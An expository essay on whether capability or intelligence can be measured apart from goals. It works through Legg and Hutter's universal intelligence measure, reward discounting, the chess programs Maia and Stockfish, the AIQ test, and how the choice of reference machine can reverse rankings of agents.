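# Definitions of intelligence that depend on goals, and whether competence can be measured apart from them

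## What it means to call one system more capable than another

Most definitions of intelligence are based on success. An intelligent person or animal solves new problems, learns from experience and copes with unfamiliar situations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for machines as well as living things, and started from psychologists' accounts of human intelligence. Many of these included the idea that an intelligent individual succeeds, or profits. Success implies a goal, but the definitions don't specify one. Neither does Legg and Hutter's working definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Much current work on AI uses the word "capability" where older work used "intelligence", but calling a system capable still leaves open what it can do. So it is unclear whether one system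 can be more capable than another in general, or only at particular things.

In chess, it seems easy to tell which of two systems is more capable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduces a chess program called Maia and compares it with Stockfish, a free program that had won five of the previous six computer chess world championships. Stockfish is a much stronger player than Maia. *ChessArena* (2025), a test of how well language models play chess, puts the version of Maia that learned from the weakest players at a rating of about 1600 on online chess sites, roughly average for a human.

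Maia's makers, however, wanted a program that would predict the move a human will play, not one that would win. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between people of similar strength. Then they gave Maia, Stockfish and a third program called Leela positions from real games, about half a million for each band of player strength, and counted how often each program picked the same move as the human. At their best, Stockfish matched 41.1 per cent of the moves, Leela 46.0 per cent and Maia 52.9 per cent. Strong chess programs get much of their strength from searching ahead through possible continuations, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added such a search to Maia, its predictions got worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

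So the question "which is the better chess program?" has two correct answers. They don't conflict because each relies on its own success criterion, a rule for deciding whether, or how far, a performance counts as success. People commonly use at least one more criterion, which is how fun and instructive a program is to play against. They found programs worse in this respect as the programs grew stronger, so chess sites limited how far ahead the programs could search, which made them better for a beginner who wants a game.

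The criterion is easier to state for chess than for divorce advice. Suppose someone getting divorced can hire either of two advisers. The first adviser's clients get more of the house and the pension, after two years of hearings. The second adviser's clients settle in four months for less money, and their arrangements for the children tend to last. These advisers differ in the results they produce, whereas the lawyers that the psychologist Robert Sternberg describes in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2005) differ in style. Some of those lawyers build airtight arguments and never enter a courtroom, while others perform well in court but analyse less well. If their clients want the same thing, a record of results could rank them. A more careful record of the two advisers' results would make the difference between them clearer, but it would not show which adviser is better.

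### Agents, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from a running score, provides terms for comparing systems. An agent is anything that maps what it has observed so far to a next action, and that mapping is its policy. Legg and Hutter mean "anything" literally, and their examples include a program that prints the digits of the square root of *e* and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from. It may also return a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing by the tester's standard.

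Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through a numerical reward instead of an instruction, because a tester cannot assume that a machine will understand words. Dog trainers use treats in a similar way, since they cannot explain a task to a dog in words. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the tester sets the goal by choosing what to reward.

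In one guessing game, someone tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads wins both. One head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while a player who always guesses "none" earns 25. If the game instead pays for wrong guesses, the player who always guesses "none" earns an average of 75 cents a round, and the other still earns 50. The players' ranking reverses even though both play exactly as before.

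A utility function similarly gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes somebody prefers. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that the numbers mean nothing apart from the preferences behind them. Suppose one spouse most wants a quick settlement, would accept a slow one, and dreads a trial. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 describe this person, and so do scores of 120, 112 and 100. Under either set, the spouse is indifferent between the slow settlement for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the quick settlement and a 40 per cent chance of a trial. The higher scores in the second set do not mean that the spouse cares more. So nobody can compare two agents by their scores if each has its own utility function, because a score of 112 for one and 6 for the other may stand for the same degree of satisfaction, or for nothing comparable.

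Rewards also cannot express some preferences. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 theorem about rewards that depend only on the present situation and not on what went before. It shows that no such reward can reproduce certain ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a judge may want an adviser to treat husbands and wives alike, and not mind whether both go to mediation or both go to court. Scoring the adviser client by client requires four rewards, one for each kind of client under each kind of advice. The two even-handed policies together collect all four rewards, and so do the two lopsided policies. The totals are equal whatever the size of each reward, so the even-handed policies cannot both score higher than both lopsided ones. Someone who scores advisers this way is no longer applying the judge's criterion, and may not realise it.

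All of this depends on an old distinction between means and ends. Abel and Ho use the example of running the Boston marathon. Following a training plan, eating properly and turning up at the starting line are means to that goal. A coach can show a runner that a training plan is bad, because whether a plan makes finishing more likely is a question of fact. Showing that the marathon is a bad goal would take a different kind of argument, if any argument could show it. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat intelligence as a matter of means. They hold that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, so long as it achieves its goals effectively. Legg and Hutter consider whether an agent could be intelligent in some abstract sense with no objective to apply its intelligence to. They answer that nobody could observe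 such intelligence, and that it would make no practical difference to anyone. This seems right as a point about testing, though it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

### Whose goal counts

If success needs a goal, the goal can be the agent's or the tester's. Sternberg uses the agent's, defining "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's own goals in life, given one's sociocultural context. On this view, if one person wants to be a scientist and another a plumber, an assessor should look at how well each has done at what they set out to do.

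IQ test scores depend partly on whether candidates share the test-maker's preference for simple explanations. A typical question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. The expected answer is 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and then yields 58. Both answers fit the data, and the test-maker rejects 58 on the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. That principle is sensible, and Legg and Hutter build their own measure around it, but it is still the test-maker's choice, and a candidate who answers 58 loses the mark.

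Sternberg's best evidence that the choice matters comes from a study near Kisumu in Kenya. He and his colleagues tested whether 85 schoolchildren could identify the herbal medicines that villagers use against infections, and whether they knew what each was for and what dose to take. Children there used this knowledge about once a week to treat themselves or others. They also took a standard test of abstract reasoning, and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, the language of their homes. Herbal knowledge did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on the vocabulary tests. The researchers think this is because many families expect their children to farm and see little use in Western schooling, so children put their time into one kind of learning or the other.

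The study is small and covers one community, and its explanation is a conjecture that fits what the anthropologists on the team had observed. It also supports Sternberg's definition imperfectly, because the herbal test measures success by what the village needs rather than by each child's own goals. A child who wanted to become an accountant in Nairobi would score badly on it. The test replaces one outside standard with another, though plausibly a better one for children who will spend their lives in the village.

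Sternberg doesn't leave the choice of goals entirely to the individual either. He wants assessors to ask whether a person has chosen a "worthwhile" set of goals. In a Big Think interview, he explains that wanting to be an axe murderer "wouldn't count", because the definition refers to goals within one's sociocultural context. The exclusion is hard to object to, but it makes a person's score depend partly on a judge's opinion of their goals, which the definition had seemed to avoid.

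With machines, a mismatch between the two goals can look just like incompetence. Maia loses at chess partly because its makers built it to do something else. One way to handle this is to assume that the system has the intended goal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when left to choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that too much or too little of a propensity can spoil a performance. The account still depends on a goal, because someone has to say what the system is supposed to be trying to do.

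### When the criterion itself gives trouble

Disputes over whether a test is fair often concern different faults. One is a proxy error, where everyone agrees on what the test should measure but the test measures it badly. The early intelligence tests that descended from Alfred Binet's work in France relied heavily on language. David Wechsler, whose own tests later became standard, objected that they disadvantaged people who were deaf or whose first language was not the language of the test. Nobody had to defend the view that deaf people are less intelligent, so better problems could settle the dispute, and Wechsler added non-verbal ones.

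In other cases the measurement is accurate but the wording is ambiguous, so the task as stated differs from the one somebody intended. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, sets the smaller goal of beating the previous day's time. Suppose a training partner awards one point for each minute gained on the day before. A runner who starts at 50 minutes over some fixed distance and steadily improves to 40 over twenty days earns 10 points. A runner who alternates between 48 and 50 minutes earns 2 points every other day, or 20 points over the same period, and is no faster at the end. The second runner is better by the stated rule. Subtracting a point for each minute lost fixes this. Gains and losses then cancel whenever a runner returns to an earlier time, so the total depends only on the starting and finishing times, and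 the alternating runner ends with no points.

Neither remedy helps when informed judges disagree about the criterion because they value different things. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. They are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter conclude that which agent is better depends on how one values early reward against later reward.

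A preference for earlier rewards is usually expressed as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it arrives. At 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of about 20 rounds, the quick agent scores 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21. The explorer scores higher only when the factor is above roughly 0.998. Two judges who agree on every figure in both agents' full records can therefore rank the agents differently without either being wrong, because one needs results this month and the other is planning for the next decade.

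It can be hard to tell whether a test is faulty or people disagree about what it should measure. The vocabulary tests in Kenya may have been perfectly good tests of readiness for secondary school, but they missed something important about the ability to get on in life. Calling this a proxy error assumes that everybody meant to measure the second thing. People who disagree about ends have an incentive to describe the other side's test as badly made, since a badly made test is easier to criticize than somebody's values.

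Some rankings stay the same when the criterion changes. Stockfish with a search depth of 15 is a much stronger player than Stockfish with a depth of 5, and it also predicts human moves better. Among players rated around 1900, where both did best, it predicted 41.1 per cent of moves, against 35.4 per cent for depth 5. Stockfish and Maia, however, trade places when the criterion changes from winning to predicting human moves. Even the two versions of Stockfish may trade places if the goal is to give a beginner an opponent he has some chance of beating.

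No ranking of agents holds under every conceivable goal if goals can be chosen freely, because for any behaviour someone can define a reward for exactly that behaviour. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. But hardly anyone who calls a person more capable than a bacterium, or one program more capable than another, means to include goals like that. They have in mind a range of goals, an ability that serves many goals, or possibly nothing definite. Is there a sense of "more capable" that stays the same when the goals change, and if it does so only for some changes, who decides which ones count?

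## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing which goals matter by counting almost all of them. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, takes every task that a computer could set an agent, gives each task a weight fixed in advance, and adds up the agent's weighted results. Every agent gets a single number, whether it acts at random or plans better than any machine could. The measure is old by the standards of AI research, but people still use it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) base their account of superintelligence on it in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter also worked on.

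### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter translated their working definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics phrase by phrase. Most of the psychologists' definitions behind it include both success and an environment that the individual does not fully know beforehand. Such an environment requires learning, since someone who knew everything in advance would not need to adapt. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities instead, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of abilities like these and leave open which ones an agent needs, so their definition can cover a machine that works nothing like a person.

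In the formal version, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂*a*₂ and so on. The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the whole history so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward.

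The game with two coins fits this scheme. The player's possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and always guessing 1 is the best policy. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in 32 per cent, so always guessing 1 earns half as much as always guessing 2. A player who counts the heads and changes the guess when the coins look biased ends up earning close to 0.5 a round with the fair coins and 0.64 with the biased ones. Averaged over three games (fair coins, coins that favour heads, and coins that favour tails by the same amount), the counting player's reward approaches 0.59 a round, compared with 0.38 for the player who always guesses 1. Universal intelligence is a similar average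 over infinitely many games.

Legg and Hutter put the goal in the environment. If they had built it into the agent, each agent would have had only one. The environment determines when rewards arrive, so a full description of it is also a full description of the test. Guessing about the same two coins is one environment if right guesses are rewarded and another if wrong guesses are. Similarly, chess with a reward for winning, where Stockfish does well, is a different environment from chess with a reward for predicting a human's move, where Maia does well.

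The agent must not control its own reward. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), an earlier and shorter version of their argument, Legg and Hutter admit that this looks odd, because the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think the most accurate model would have a third component, a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat it as part of the environment.

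Legg and Hutter required a goal because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent with no objective. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) agree that measurement requires a goal. They allow that intelligence might be partly "contemplative", but they cannot conceive of how to measure it in an agent without any goal-driven behaviour, because a tester can evaluate only actions. A drawback of scoring agents by reward is that an agent that pursues something else will usually get a low score, however skilled it is.

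### Reward now or reward later

The definition also uses the value of an agent π in an environment μ, written *V*(π, μ), which is the agent's expected total reward. Without some restriction, these totals cannot always distinguish better agents from worse ones, since an agent that earns 0.9 in every round and one that earns 0.2 both collect an infinite amount over endless rounds. The definition must therefore keep the total finite, and each way of doing so favours some agents over others.

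At round 640, the agent that explores first and then earns 1.0 overtakes the one that earns 0.9 from the start. Legg and Hutter's 2006 version includes a pair of agents for which looking only at the very long run doesn't solve this problem. In a game where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action, one agent chooses at random throughout. The other chooses 0 for 100 rounds, 1 until round 5,000, and at random after that. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 50 points and the second has none. After 5,000 rounds they have about 2,500 and 4,900. Both then earn about half a point a round, so their long-run averages are equal, although the second agent has done something much smarter.

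Discounting future rewards would settle such cases, but each discount factor would give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter want a single one. Any fixed horizon is also too short for some task, as looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They consider dividing the reward in round *i* by *i*², which makes an agent look ahead about as far as it has already lived, much as people seldom plan for more years than they have lived. In the end they choose a simpler rule. They limit the total reward from any environment to at most 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no discounting.

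This moves the choice of time preference into the environments. For example, the rewards in the game played by the quick agent and the explorer can be scaled in two ways. Shrinking them by 5 per cent each round favours the quick agent. Giving a thousandth of the original reward in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and nothing after that, favours the explorer. Legg and Hutter's sum includes both versions, along with every other computable reward schedule, so which agent scores higher depends on the weight given to each schedule. Their measure needs no discount factor, but someone still has to choose the weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that when a task has no fixed end, the trade-off between short-term and long-term reward has no unique solution, and that one has to choose a scheme.

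### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter limit the "wide range of environments" to computable ones, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Most possible environments, meaning rules for producing observations and rewards, have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most have hardly any structure for an agent to learn. Outcomes in a computable environment can still be random. For a fair coin, a very short program can give the probability of heads, though no program can predict the toss. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are computable in this sense, so the restriction excludes little that an agent might meet.

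Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would leave nothing to add. Many different environments could have produced the observations an agent has seen, and the agent must guess which one it is in. The usual advice is Occam's razor, the principle behind the 2, 4, 6, 8 question, which favors the simplest environment that fits the observations. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents that follow this advice, at least on average, so they give simpler environments more weight.

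The words "on average" matter because good judgement sometimes leads to a bad result. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If you say "Yes" you get the note, and if you say "No" he keeps it. After a dozen notes, any sensible person says "Yes". Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot you if you say "Yes" to the thirteenth. Someone less intelligent, who had not noticed the pattern, might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what you knew. So a measure of intelligence should reward the actions most likely to succeed on the available evidence, and the result of a single game is not enough to identify those actions.

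The dim player still does better in the game with the gunman, but the weighting makes that game contribute little to the total. Its program needs everything that the plain game's program needs, plus code that singles out the thirteenth round, so it is longer and the game gets less weight. Its effect is also roughly cancelled by that of another game, about equally long to describe, in which the thirteenth "No" is fatal. The plain game, in which "Yes" is always rewarded, therefore decides the comparison.

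Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it. For an environment μ, *K*(μ) is in effect the length of the shortest description of its rules. That length depends on the machine, or programming language, used to write the description, and changing the machine can change how agents rank.

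An environment with complexity *K*(μ) gets the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ),

with the sum running over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1. Υ is the Greek capital upsilon. In words, it is the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, and added up.

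Complexity in this formula is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment full of elaborate relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but as easy as possible. A game that rewards finding the prime factors of enormous numbers has short rules but is too hard for nearly everyone. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns which hypothesis about the world to believe, and an agent has to form that belief before it can know whether the world will be easy.

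The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, like the idea of tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that people mean very different things by "simple", and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. This objection has a partial mathematical answer. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, so any weights with a finite sum must approach zero as complexity grows without bound. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable in the long run. But this doesn't determine how fast the weights should shrink, or rule out giving a moderately complicated environment more weight than a trivial one. On those points Dominitz and Manski seem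 to be right that Legg and Hutter have chosen an assumption, and the ranking of real agents may well depend on it.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes another way to compare agents, notes that performance in environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines Υ, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A limit of 100 bits still allows up to about 10³⁰ programs, but it probably excludes most of what people care about, such as hospitals, which take far more than 100 bits to describe.

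Legg and Hutter's 2006 version also writes the formula in a way that bears on whether the measure avoids choosing a goal. Because values add up, Υ(π) equals the agent's value in a single mixed environment, which picks one of the environments at random according to their weights and gives the agent whatever reward it earns there. This mixed environment has its own reward, like any other. An agent with high universal intelligence does well in it, which is impressive because it contains so many others. But the weights determine how much each goal counts, and someone who weighted the goals differently could rank the same agents differently.

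### What scores high and what scores low

Among agents that aren't trying to fail, Legg and Hutter rank one that acts at random lowest. It scores above zero because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity.

IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also scores very low. It excels in one environment and is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. Its skill at chess also adds very little to its score, because the measure gives complex environments little weight. Even if the rules of chess took only 50 bits to write down, a large underestimate, a perfect record there would add less than 10⁻¹⁵ to the score. An agent that earned 0.01 more in a single environment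 of 10 bits would gain about ten billion times as much.

A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter then describe better versions. One environment rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner cannot work this out because it doesn't remember its own last action, but a version that tracks the last two rounds can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Rewards halve each round, so climbing and then sliding earns over five times as much as resting twice. An agent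 that looks only at the next reward will still rest, but a version that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb.

Each new agent can exploit every regularity that the previous one could, so Legg and Hutter infer that it scores higher. The inference is plausible but not proven. The agent with the longer memory has a much bigger table to fill, and in the coin game, where one toss has no bearing on the next, the extra entries only slow its learning, so it does worse. Whether it does better overall depends on how much weight such environments are given. Legg and Hutter concede that more complicated agents are usually hard to rank by theory. They don't place humans on the scale. People should manage the very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for the information human senses provide, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than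 people.

By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from its equations. AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and starts with the same weights as in Υ. After each round it gives more weight to the environments that fit what happened. It then considers all the ways the future might unfold and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As Genewein and colleagues explain, this doesn't mean that AIXI does best in every environment. In the game with the gunman it would presumably say "Yes". They add that a more specialised system, such as a large language model, may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI eventually overtakes such systems as the set gets broader, provided it has had all the same training data.

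Nobody can build AIXI because it is incomputable. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require knowing which programs ever finish running, and no general method can determine this. AIXI also considers only computable environments, so it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI.

Υ does not measure the resources an agent uses to achieve its performance. Schaul and colleagues point out that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computing time and so would never act in practice. Legg and Hutter intend this. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. By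 their definition, it is intelligent if it succeeds across a wide enough range of environments, however it does so. Others think that what lies behind a performance matters. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, objects to scoring skill without regard to the knowledge and practice that produced it.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that "all computable tasks" may be too broad a set for comparisons with humans. Limiting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks extra weight, would make the score more relevant to us, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are. Legg and Hutter designed the measure so that it would not depend on any one culture's or species' judgement of that kind.

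### A test that runs on a computer

Since nobody can compute Υ, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that estimates something close to it. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their main trick was to avoid calculating *K* by sampling programs at random. If one writes a program by choosing random bits until it is complete, the chance of getting any particular program halves with each bit of its length, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. Legg and Veness could then generate thousands of random programs, treat each one as an environment, and take an agent's plain average score.

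Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces a random value. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions, and the first two symbols of its output become the reward and the observation. They discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 steps in a round and those that lacked an instruction to read input or one to write output. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards counted as gains or losses, so that an agent acting at random would average exactly zero.

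Legg and Veness's "An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" drops the cap on total reward, because there is no general way to tell whether a random program will respect it. Discounting was an alternative, but it shrinks the rewards from late rounds, when an agent has learnt most. The test instead runs each trial for a fixed number of rounds and counts every round equally, so the tester still sets a time preference by choosing the number of rounds.

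Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. Random acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate how good each action is in each situation, and Q(λ) also passes credit back to actions taken some rounds earlier. HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, with a limited model of the world and limited planning. In trials of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in that order, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. In shorter trials every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost the top place while the others kept their order. Attempts to modify MC-AIXI to score as well in short runs failed. Legg and Veness think that its complex model of the world learns slowly but does better in the end.

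Schaul and colleagues propose a test that is more favourable to slow learners. An agent has a fixed amount of time and decides for itself when to stop practising, and only what it earns afterwards counts. With enough time, the explorer would score 1.0 under this rule and the quick agent 0.9. Under Legg and Veness's rule, which of the two scores higher depends on the length of the trial.

The six agents kept the same order when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols available or swapped the positions of reward and observation. They found it reassuring that the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, but they cautioned that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct, and that they had tried only one programming language. Another group repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). Its scores for Freq and the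 three Q-type learners agreed well with the originals, but its scores for MC-AIXI did not, so MC-AIXI's first place is the least secure part of the ranking.

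## How the weighting of environments decides the ranking

Suppose two agents, A and B, face only three environments: a maze, a card game and an auction. A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in each of the others. B earns 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in each of the others. Their universal intelligence depends on how many bits it takes to describe each environment, which depends on the language used. A programming language with built-in commands for grids might describe the maze in 1 bit, the card game in 2 and the auction in 3, which gives them weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A then scores 0.525 and B scores 0.5. A language built for trading might describe the auction in 1 bit, the card game in 2 and the maze in 3. With those weights, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.65.

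Both agents behave as before. Real environments take far more than 3 bits, but adding the same number of bits to all three shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. A ranks higher whenever the maze has more than 6/11 (about 55 per cent) of the total weight. The maze has 57 per cent under the grid language, so A ranks higher, and 14 per cent under the trading language, so the other agent does.

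The invariance theorem might seem to rule this out. In the theory, a language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the one a tester picks is the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translating program. So an environment's shortest description on one machine can be longer than its shortest description on another by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every environment. Legg and Hutter conclude that complexity is nearly independent of the machine.

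But changing an environment's complexity by a fixed number of bits changes its weight by a fixed factor, which can reverse a ranking. The theorem holds in the example, since no description changes by more than 2 bits and so no weight changes by more than a factor of 4. In general, if two machines differ by at most *c* bits, switching can divide one agent's score by up to 2^*c* and multiply another's by as much, so an agent is certain to keep its lead only if its score was more than 4^*c* times its rival's. With *c* = 2 its score must be more than 16 times as high, and A's was only 5 per cent higher. With a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it must be more than about 10⁶⁰ times as high. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, find the same factor of 4^*c* when they study prediction, and warn that such constants may be large.

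Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, and they think the ranking of their simple learning agents is not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they don't prove either claim.

The theorem does limit how much the choice of machine matters for predictors. A program that predicts a sequence sees what came next whether or not it guessed right, so a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that number only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes.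 If a bad assumption keeps it from trying something, it may never get evidence that the assumption was wrong.

### Rigging the machine

A universal machine can still weight environments very unevenly. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to build one that gives any chosen environment a weight of one half. If that environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning, the program "1" produces chess. Programs that start with one to nine zeros and then a 1 never finish. A program that starts with ten zeros runs whatever follows as an ordinary machine would, so the machine is still universal. But all environments other than chess have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. Deep Blue, whose universal intelligence had been close to zero, scores at least a half if it always wins. An agent that never wins scores less than a thousandth,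 however well it does elsewhere.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine could be seen as a feature. There are many kinds of intelligence, and a tester who wants to measure chess intelligence can choose a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program. That seems reasonable, but it gives up on a single scale that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

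AIXI's prior, the probability it assigns to each environment before it has observed anything, depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, describe two choices of machine that make AIXI behave absurdly.

The "indifference prior" gives an AIXI that cares only about a fixed number of rounds no reason to prefer any action. It comes from a machine on which every program must begin with one extra bit for each of those rounds. The bit determines whether the two actions swap their effects in that round. Each environment therefore comes in every possible swapped version, all with equal weight. The two actions earn the same on average across these versions, so all agents are equally intelligent by this measure.

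The "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left button. Leike and Hutter add an environment that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks the rule, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose this environment has 99 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps pressing left as long as it expects more than about 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would have given a reward of 1 in every round. Experience cannot correct the mistake, because a world with hell and a world without it look the same to an agent that never breaks the rule. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI might predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse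 than tossing a coin.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence only if the tester uses the same machine that AIXI does. If an engineer builds AIXI on a machine with a terrible dogma and a tester scores it on an ordinary machine, its score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The tester can also lower AIXI's score by giving 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

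These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their results show that a stable ranking isn't guaranteed, but leave open whether two languages a programmer might use would rank two capable systems differently. Legg and Veness's computer test used only one language, so it doesn't settle that either.

### Ranking without weights

One could avoid weights by calling one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that no other agent beats in this sense is Pareto optimal. With only the maze, the card game and the auction, an agent C that earned 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 would be worse than A, but A and B would remain unranked.

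Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not set it apart. If an agent C and a rival behave differently, there is some history after which they act differently. A program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as C does and nothing to an agent that does not. C earns more reward in that environment, so the rival does not do at least as well as C everywhere. By the same argument, AIXI does not do at least as well everywhere as an agent that always presses the left button. Narrowing the comparison to simple environments doesn't help much, because the environment in the proof needs only a finite number of internal states. Ranking agents without weighting environments requires a tighter restriction on what counts as an environment, as in the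 statistician David Blackwell's ordering of sources of information.

Most agents can therefore be ranked against each other only by adding up their results. This requires success in a maze and success in an auction to be comparable enough to go into one total, an assumption that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls commensurability.

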